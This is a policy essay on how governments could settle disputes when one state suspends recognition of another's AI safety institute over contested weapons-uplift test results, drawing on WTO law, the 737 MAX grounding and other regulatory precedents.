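The legal argument is over the words "it considers". The United States reads them as making the whole exception self-judging, which would leave a panel nothing to review. The first panel to interpret the article rejected that reading in April 2019, in a dispute over Russia's limits on Ukrainian goods crossing its territory, according to Inside U.S. Trade's *Latest WTO panel report gives U.S. little window for win*. The panel decided for itself whether an emergency existed. It left Russia to judge what was necessary but required a plausible connection between the emergency and the restrictions, and Russia won on that test. In 2022, other panels found no such emergency behind American steel and aluminium tariffs or American labelling rules for goods from Hong Kong. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception*, a law review article, describes the United States as "largely alone"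 in its reading.

Under the panels' reading, the exception fits some cases of weapons uplift better than others. B could cite the clause on nuclear materials if a model helped people enrich uranium. But a model that helps a lone criminal make a toxin has little to do with arms traffic or military supplies, and B would struggle to call its relations with A an emergency when it had promised to accept A's tests. B may not need the exception, because national security is already a legitimate aim under ordinary WTO rules.

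The United States' *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026) would change this if members adopted its proposal. It asks them to agree on an authoritative interpretation of the security exceptions in the treaties on goods, services and intellectual property. A panel would then note that a member had invoked the exception and stop there, according to the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026). Naidu (2026), in *IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform*, warns that this would create a zone of immunity for industrial policy that most developing countries couldn't use. In this field, B could shut out a rival's models just by invoking the security exception. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that a two-day General Council meeting that autumn produced no decisions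 on reform.

The exception covers only WTO duties, so A and B would have to decide whether to copy it into their own agreement. They could let it justify restricting a model in B's territory. It shouldn't justify suspending the institute, because B's security interests have no bearing on whether A's testers switched the safeguards off.

### Appeals with no court

A favourable panel report may not help A either. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of new members. It did so for the 100th time on 25 September 2026 (McLoone, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*, 2026). A government that loses can still appeal, and since nobody can hear the appeal, the report never becomes binding. Officials call this an appeal into the void. Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form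 key focus for WTO* (2026) reports 25 such appeals, and four in the past year.

Governments still use the panels. In November 2026, Brazil asked for one to review American duties, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). By March 2026, 61 members had joined an interim arrangement that sends appeals between them to arbitration, and arbitrators had resolved two appeals under it. If A and B both belonged to it, neither could appeal into the void against the other. The United States, home to several of the leading AI developers, is not a member.

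### Evidence that A cannot see

Even if A and B agree on who decides, B may be unwilling to show the decider its evidence. The transcripts from B's test could contain a working recipe for a toxin. B may have learned its best prompts from an intelligence source, and disclosing them could expose that source. The developer may also object that the logs reveal how its classifiers work.

Existing agreements offer little help. The confidentiality rule in the 1998 agreement doesn't mention weapons knowledge or state secrets. *The National Security Exception at the WTO* describes Article XXI(a), which lets a WTO member withhold any information whose disclosure it considers contrary to its essential security interests. B could therefore accuse A's institute based on a test that nobody else may see. A has no defence if the reviewer accepts the accusation on trust, but if the reviewer ignores the secret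 evidence, B may have to recognize an institute that it has good reason to distrust.

B could show the evidence only to experts with security clearance. They could read the transcripts and, without repeating any recipe, report whether B graded them correctly. But vetting can take months, so A and B would have to clear a list of people in advance, and each would be tempted to clear only those it expects to agree with it. Many suitable people have also worked for one of the institutes. And A can't answer evidence it hasn't seen. British courts have a similar problem in some national security cases, where a cleared advocate sees the secret material but generally can't discuss it afterward with the person whose interests they represent.

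A retest inside A's own facility would keep the model and A's records where they are. This may be the only practical place for some tests. Scholefield and colleagues cite research suggesting that institutes may be able to run tests that need deep model access and security clearance only on models developed in their own country. But A, the accused party, would control the machines, and B would have to enter its secret prompts into them. A could also run a weaker version of the model than the one it certified, and a matching hash on a stored file doesn't prove that the server is using that file. Observers would help, and hardware attestation, in which a chip issues a signed record of the software it is running, might too. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh list attestation as a technique to explore, so it isn't ready to be relied on in a dispute between governments.

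B could instead disclose its results and keep its methods secret. It might report the model version, the safeguard settings, the number of runs and the scores. That is enough for a public explanation but not for a fair hearing, because A can't tell from a score whether the model looked up the answers online.

Sampling would make this third approach more useful. If B has 200 transcripts and has graded 20 of them wrongly, a cleared expert who reads 20 at random would see a tenth of the dangerous material and have an 89 percent chance of finding at least one mistake. If only four are wrong, the chance falls to 35 percent, but four mistakes in 200 would seldom change the result. B should give the expert a hash of every transcript before the draw, so that it can't replace an unfavorable one afterwards.

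A reviewer needs to see less when the charge is narrower. An expert can confirm that A's institute scored refusals as wrong answers without reading anything dangerous, because refusals contain no weapons instructions. To check A's defence, the expert needs the dates, settings and question numbers of the second set of runs, but not the answers. Review would be much harder if B had accused A's graders of failing to recognize a correct answer about toxins, since the reviewer would have to read the answers and know the chemistry. The need for secrecy is therefore another reason for B to base its suspension on a broken promise where it can.

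### Proposals for AI

Governments and researchers have proposed several international bodies for AI, but have said much less about how to settle a dispute between two institutes. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would require audits of models above a set amount of training compute and let an international network of AI safety institutes pause development if the risk were unacceptable. They think the institutes would probably have to recognize one another's results. Such a network could appoint a panel from its other members to settle the dispute between A and B, and its power to pause development would give the panel's findings some force.

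The paper reviews the arguments of critics who doubt that states could agree on such a treaty soon. They point to economic and geopolitical competition, the different policies of the United States, China and the EU, and the slowness of negotiation and ratification. They would rather strengthen the existing summits, standards bodies and institutes. The history of nuclear inspection partly supports them. States approved the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1956, but the treaty that expanded its mandate came only in 1968. There is also a technical objection. Britain's institute has said that evaluations can't yet act as a "certification" that a system is safe. If so, an international panel would be ruling on certificates that the tests can't fully support.

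The United Nations has committed to an independent scientific panel on AI. That panel could tell an arbitrator what researchers generally know about elicitation, but a body that writes broad assessments is poorly suited to examining one institute's logs. The new US-China channel is for exchanging warnings and has no power to judge them.

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's report of November 2026 is more cautious than the treaty proposal. It recommends that institutes start by exchanging methods and running joint evaluations, and only "gradually explore" mutual recognition. For AI agents and open models, it also suggests exploring channels for resolving disputes. This order is sensible because institutes that have tested models together will have fewer disputes and will know whom to trust to decide those that remain. But if states wait for a dispute before choosing who decides it, each will favour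 whoever is most likely to agree with it.

### The same dispute before two deciders

Suppose A and B have a list of cleared experts and a rule that a technical panel must report within sixty days. A asks for a panel on 30 September, the day the suspension begins, and the three members start work on 7 October. A week later they visit A's institute and read the run records. They find that the second set of runs is real but covers only 40 of the 120 toxin questions that A's institute had promised to ask with safeguards off. On 29 November they report that B overlooked those runs and that A's institute still broke its promise. The suspension stands, and the institute knows it has 80 questions left to run.

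If A goes to the WTO instead, it must first consult B. In the second hormone dispute, the panel began 101 days after the request for consultations. At that pace, A's panel would begin on 9 January. The table shows when A would get an answer if the rest of the case moved as fast as each hormone dispute did.

| Time after the suspension begins | Technical panel | WTO, pace of the first hormone dispute | WTO, pace of the second |
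|---|---|---|---|
| Panel begins | 1 week | 3 months | 3 months |
| Panel reports | 2 months | 18 months | 41 months |
| Appeal ends | No appeal | 23 months | 47 months |

The WTO panel would also answer a different question, because it applies WTO law and couldn't order B to honour the recognition agreement. It might decide only whether B had good grounds for doubting that A's tests were as reliable as its own, without considering the 40 questions. The panel would report more than a year after the suspension began, so a suspension that lapsed after six months, as the model clause provides, would already have ended. A's developers would normally get no compensation for lost sales, because WTO remedies apply to future conduct.

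This comparison favors the technical panel because it sets a planned timetable against what actually happened. The second hormone panel was also supposed to take six months and took 37. A proportional delay would turn sixty days into about a year. A and B can reduce the risk by naming substitute experts and requiring the panel to rule on the sixtieth day with whatever evidence it has. If one side has withheld its logs, the panel should assume that the logs support the other side.

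## The diplomatic cost of calling a partner's assessment deficient

A panel can rule that State B was right to suspend recognition of State A's institute, but the ruling won't repair relations between the two governments. B still needs A's test records, help from A's developers, and A's warnings about the next dangerous model. A can withhold much of this without breaking any agreement.

### Five costs, and how the announcement adds to them

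Retaliation is the most obvious consequence. A could suspend its recognition of B's institute in return, or hold up an unrelated deal on fishing rights. A could also stop sharing test results, so that B learns of problems later. A's developers lose sales in B, and A's institute loses standing with other governments. The longest-lasting effect may be that testers who have seen one institute punished keep quiet about their own mistakes.

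Part of each cost comes from the finding itself, so B can't avoid it. The rest depends on how B announces the finding.

| Cost | What the finding causes | What a harsh announcement adds |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation | A wants the restriction lifted | A's ministers have to answer an insult in public |
| Loss of shared results | Both institutes must recheck old results before using them | A stops sending new ones |
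| Harm to A's developers | One model loses sales in B | Buyers elsewhere avoid A's other models |
| Weaker standing | Other states learn that the institute missed something | They assume incompetence before anyone knows the cause |
| Reluctance to report | Testers see that mistakes have consequences | Testers see that admissions make headlines |

Publicly criticizing A's institute can spread the commercial damage to other models it has certified. Suppose the institute has certified twenty models, and B's restriction on one of them costs its developer 10 million dollars. If B announces that "A's testing can't be trusted" and developers lose another 500,000 dollars on each of the other nineteen, the total loss rises to 19.5 million dollars, nearly double, with no gain in safety.

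An institute's reluctance to report its mistakes depends on what happens to those that do. Suppose A's institute discovers a mistake in its old tests. A suspension would cost it 10 million dollars, and B has a 30 percent chance of finding the mistake by itself, so staying silent has an expected cost of 3 million. If reporting the mistake leads to the same suspension, it costs the full 10 million, and the institute has no reason to report except honesty. B can raise its chance of finding mistakes by auditing more often, but it is probably cheaper to ensure that an institute loses much less by reporting a mistake than by hiding it.

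### The Boeing 737 MAX

The best-known case of regulators overruling an authority they had relied on comes from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the Boeing 737 MAX 8, and regulators elsewhere had relied heavily on its assessment. A Lion Air MAX 8 crashed in Indonesia in October 2018. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX 8 crashed shortly after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board.

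China's regulator was the first major one to act, ordering the country's airlines on 11 March to stop flying the 737 MAX. Flight Safety Foundation's *EASA Suspends 737 MAX Operations* (2019) lists Ethiopia, Indonesia, Singapore, Australia, Britain, France and Germany among the countries that took similar action. EASA, Europe's common aviation regulator, suspended all MAX 8 and MAX 9 flights in Europe from 19:00 UTC on 12 March as a precaution.

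Regulators usually wait for the authority in the country that designed an aircraft to issue a safety order, and then adopt it. EASA's *Suspension of Flight Operations* (2019) for the Boeing 737 MAX lists "None" in the field for that order. On the same day, the FAA maintained that its review gave no basis for grounding the aircraft. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, citing new evidence from the crash site and satellite data.

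China and the United States were in a trade war at the time, so Americans could easily have dismissed the Chinese order as politics. That became much harder once Europe, Australia and Singapore had done the same. B could likewise share the diplomatic consequences of a restriction if other states that rely on A's certificates act alongside it. But regulators who copy one another don't provide independent evidence, so B shouldn't count ten restrictions based on its own August test as ten confirmations.

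#### Europe's own review

EASA set four conditions for the 737 MAX's return, according to AirlineRatings' *European safety agency gives green light to 737 MAX*. Investigators had to understand both accidents well enough, EASA had to approve Boeing's design changes and finish an independent review of the design that went beyond those changes, and pilots had to receive adequate training.

The FAA published its final approval of the modified aircraft on 20 November 2020. Business Traveler USA's *Regulators Clear 737 Max for Return to Europe’s Skies* (2021) reports that Brazil and Canada also cleared it before Europe did. EASA approved it on 27 January 2021, 68 days after the FAA. Its director, Patrick Ky, said the agency had worked "in full independence" of Boeing and the FAA, according to The Vibes' *EU regulator clears Boeing 737 MAX for flight* (2021). EASA had run its own flight tests and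 simulator sessions.

#### Less reliance without a suspension

Europe doesn't appear to have formally suspended recognition of the FAA. Its aviation agreement with the United States would have let it stop accepting disputed findings, but nothing in the public record suggests that it did. EASA said it was working closely with the FAA during the review.

Instead, EASA began doing more of its own checks. Ky told the European Parliament that the agency had become less and less involved in FAA-approved projects since the agreement took effect in May 2011. It would now take a more independent role in judging American aircraft, according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021). The FAA kept its legal status but lost some of the trust that had made its approvals valuable abroad.

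This approach is attractive because it would let B protect itself without accusing A's institute of anything. B would need an agreement that lets it choose how much to check. If B must either accept every certificate or suspend recognition of the institute, it will end up making accusations it would rather avoid. A and B could instead let the relying state retest any certified model at its own expense while the model stays on sale.

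Informal distrust also disadvantages A. A suspension notice gives reasons, so A's institute can rebut them or fix the problems. If B simply starts checking everything again, the institute has no specific criticism to answer and no way to show that it has improved. B should tell A which doubts led to the extra checks and what would end them.

### Mexico's two years in Category 2

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publicly rates foreign aviation authorities. It puts a country in Category 1 if its authority meets international safety standards and in Category 2 if it doesn't. On 25 May 2021, after a reassessment that ended in February, the FAA moved Mexico to Category 2. The agency judged the authority's oversight and didn't accuse particular airlines of being unsafe.

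Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but couldn't add new ones, and American airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican flights under their own flight numbers. Mexico changed its aviation law and worked with FAA experts on the faults. The FAA restored Category 1 on 14 September 2023, almost 28 months after the downgrade.

The verdict probably helped bring about reforms that private advice alone might not have. A minister will find it harder to ignore airlines that can't open new routes than a confidential letter from a foreign regulator. But the downgrade penalized those airlines for the authority's faults. Whatever the FAA's motives were, it also gave an advantage to their American competitors, which could keep adding flights to Mexico.

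A public rating for AI institutes would have similar effects. It would warn states that have no institute of their own and give A a strong reason to correct its testing. But it would reduce months of evidence to a single grade, which buyers might apply to every model from A. B could limit the damage by publishing separate ratings for biological, chemical and cyber tests and listing the corrections needed to restore each one. The rule that kept existing Mexican flights running is also worth copying, provided B can still restrict an individual model.

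### Switzerland and recognition as leverage

A state can also end recognition without finding any fault in the other side's work. EU rules require investment firms to trade certain shares on EU exchanges or on foreign exchanges that the EU recognizes as equivalent. In December 2017, the European Commission recognized the Swiss exchanges for one year and made an extension depend on progress towards a broader treaty, under which Switzerland would have followed EU law more closely in areas where it shares the EU's market.

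The Commission granted six more months, but it wasn't satisfied with the progress and let recognition lapse at the end of June 2019. Switzerland had prepared by barring EU exchanges from trading Swiss shares as of 1 July. EU firms were then free to trade those shares in Switzerland, because the EU's requirement didn't apply to shares that had no significant trading on EU exchanges. Much of the business moved to Zurich, so the lapse did the Swiss exchange little harm.

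Switzerland fared worse with medical devices. New EU device rules applied from 26 May 2021, and the two sides had to update their mutual recognition agreement to match. The EU wouldn't update it without progress on the broader treaty, and the Swiss government abandoned the treaty talks the day the rules began to apply. Swiss manufacturers then needed representatives in the EU and new labels, and the EU stopped accepting certificates from Switzerland's assessment body.

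The EU linked these matters because it wanted any country with deep access to its market to accept common rules and a way to settle disputes. That reason has nothing to do with whether a Swiss laboratory can test a pacemaker. Once a government uses recognition as a bargaining tool, its partners have good reason to doubt its next technical complaint.

AI rules are likely to change more often than rules on pacemakers, so B would have many chances to do the same. B could revise its uplift threshold each year and decline to update the agreement until A gave way on tariffs. A and B could prevent this by agreeing that recognition continues for twelve months after any rule change while A's institute learns the new test. B could still run the new test itself during that year. Recognition also shouldn't expire on a date only B can extend, because B could then end it without giving reasons.

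### Britain's access to American models

AI institutes depend on access to models, and a developer's home government can interfere with that access. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give Britain's AI Security Institute their newest models until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which relays a Politico report. A US official said Washington wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models.

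Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, though the British government played down its effect. Anthropic hadn't given the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to a set of American organizations. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that his staff had still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

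The request seems to have lasted only a few weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that the Trump administration had reversed it, though Trump's representatives and the two companies didn't immediately respond to Reuters. The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute would be able to test new models before release. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* credits his lobbying. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that when Narayan was asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that anyone who relies on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

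Nothing suggests that Washington was punishing Britain for a test result, but the same request to developers would be an effective way to retaliate if B criticized an American institute. Developers give early access voluntarily, so a government could ask them to stop without breaching a treaty or admitting why. B could still test the public version of a model but would lose access to the version without safeguards.

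Cooperation had already weakened before the request. Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the American institute planned to work with the British one on safety feedback to the two companies. Rachovitsa writes in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* that the United States then stayed out of the second and third joint testing exercises of the international network of institutes, which Britain helped to lead. So if A stopped cooperating after a dispute, B might be wrong to blame its own announcement.

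In April 2026, Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that the country would also work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, while insisting that its American relationship remained deep (ARY News, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). Those partners can share methods and staff, but they can't provide a model that an American company hasn't released. B would get better protection from a clause barring either government from asking its developers to reduce an institute's access because of a dispute over test results.

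### Notice between the United States and China

Rivals may need to warn each other about a dangerous model even if neither would accept the other's certificates. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports. They also began a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits.

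The US-China channel could work well for reporting weapons uplift because neither country has promised to recognize the other's tests. If Chinese testers found that an American model helps novices make a toxin, China could pass on the warning without suspending anything, and the United States could act on it without conceding that an American institute had done poor work. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists bioweapons among the dangers that both countries care about.

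Such a finding may not count as an incident. The specialists interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly expect the channel to handle events such as an AI agent breaking into the other country's computers or a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. A test result might fall below that threshold if no one has been hurt.

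The public statements also do not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports. No public evidence shows that either side has sent a warning through the channel.

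A political dispute could also close the channel. China suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but hardly used it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

Each side also has reason to say little. A warning that includes the prompts could teach a rival how to get more out of its own model, and even a warning without them shows what the sender's testers can detect. The two governments could agree on a short form that gives the model version, the kind of harm, its severity and a technical contact, which would be enough for the other side to start its own test.

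### Ways to lower the cost

B's best option is usually to act on the model first and deal with the institute later. EASA, for example, grounded the MAX on the third day and took almost two years over its own review. A's government also has less reason to resent an order about one model, since it may want that model fixed too.

B loses almost nothing by wording its announcement carefully. On 2 August, B could announce that its institute had found uplift above the agreed threshold, that A's institute had used a different protocol in March, and that nobody yet knew why the results differed. This is all true and leaves B free to criticize A's institute later. By 1 September, however, B knows from logs that A's institute counted refusals as wrong answers. No-fault wording would now be misleading, and other states that rely on A's institute would have reason to feel deceived. B should state the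 error plainly and add that it found the error in logs that A handed over.

Private notice gives A time to prepare an answer before reporters call. A day is enough if A has staff on duty, and B can issue its restriction in the meantime. A may also use the time to lobby B's ministers or warn the investors of A's developers, so B should set the publication time before it sends the notice.

A joint retest also helps, because A's own scientists sign the result, and a minister in A will find it harder to dismiss a report his own staff helped write than one from B's institute alone. A could delay the retest by arguing over the protocol, so the restriction should stay in place until the retest is finished, and B should be free to publish its own results if the two institutes haven't started within thirty days. The institutes will also work together more easily if they have run joint tests before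 a dispute arises.

Automatic triggers can take the decision away from ministers. The agreement could require a joint retest whenever two recognized institutes get results on opposite sides of the threshold. A retest would then be routine and wouldn't imply that A had done anything wrong.

Suspending recognition automatically after one missed danger would be a mistake. Even sound institutes occasionally miss a danger, so this rule would eventually suspend most of them and give them a reason to avoid difficult models. If A and B want automatic suspension, they should tie it to conduct that cleared experts can confirm, such as an institute's failure to run a test it had promised.

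### The risk of a late warning

Critics could say that this tact will delay warnings, and the MAX case partly supports them. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA told airlines how pilots should respond to the fault, but the aircraft kept flying. In December 2018, the FAA estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing didn't fix it, according to an analysis that a US congressional committee later disclosed. Regulators abroad continued to rely on the FAA's judgment until the Ethiopian crash, 132 days after the Lion Air crash.

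Delay is expensive in B's case too. On the earlier figures for a sixty-day restriction, with a 44 percent chance that the uplift is real, each day of restriction averts about $367,000 of harm and costs about $167,000. If B waited a week to avoid offending A, it would lose a net $1.4 million. If five other states of the same size relied on the same certificate and B didn't tell them, they would lose another $7 million in total over that week.

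B should therefore share its notice with other relying states but not with the press. Telling those states makes a leak more likely, but their people are exposed to the same model. If a warning would help hospitals or software companies protect themselves, B should warn them too, even if that makes the dispute public.

B can restrict the model sooner without condemning A's institute sooner. Regulators grounded the MAX within three days without proving that the FAA had been careless, and they could have grounded it in December without attacking the FAA's competence. The harder problem is that officials may not keep the two decisions separate. An official who spends the year negotiating with A will be tempted to wait for one more test before restricting A's most valuable model. B could give the decision to a safety regulator that has no part in those negotiations, and require it to decide within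 48 hours of a confirmed finding.

### The risk of protectionism

B might instead suspend recognition of foreign institutes too readily if doing so causes little trouble. Suppose a suspension keeps A's new models out of B for six months, and B's developers earn an extra 5 million dollars a month as a result. They would gain 30 million dollars in total. No-fault wording and a private letter would make such a suspension easier, because A's government would have less to protest about.

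If a technical panel can end a baseless suspension after sixty days, the gain from it falls to about 10 million. It would be better still to require B to test A's new models itself during the suspension, free of charge and as quickly as A's institute normally does. A's developers could then still enter the market, and B's developers would gain almost nothing. Having to pay for the tests would also make B think harder about whether it needed the suspension.

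Free testing has limits. If B's institute couldn't replace a biology trial in time, B would have to let developers use another recognized institute. If none could do the work, A's developers would still suffer, and A would have to rely on the panel to check B's reasons.

B should also test its own developers' models with the test that A's institute failed to run, and publish how many it restricted. If B finds faults only in foreign models, its developers may be unusually good, but its partners are entitled to ask for the test transcripts. The Swiss cases would have failed an even simpler check, because the EU never claimed that the exchange or the laboratory had done poor work.

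These rules make a suspension less humiliating for A and more expensive for B. A government with real evidence can bear the expense for a few months to protect its own people, but one that only wants to help its own companies would be paying to test their competitors' products.
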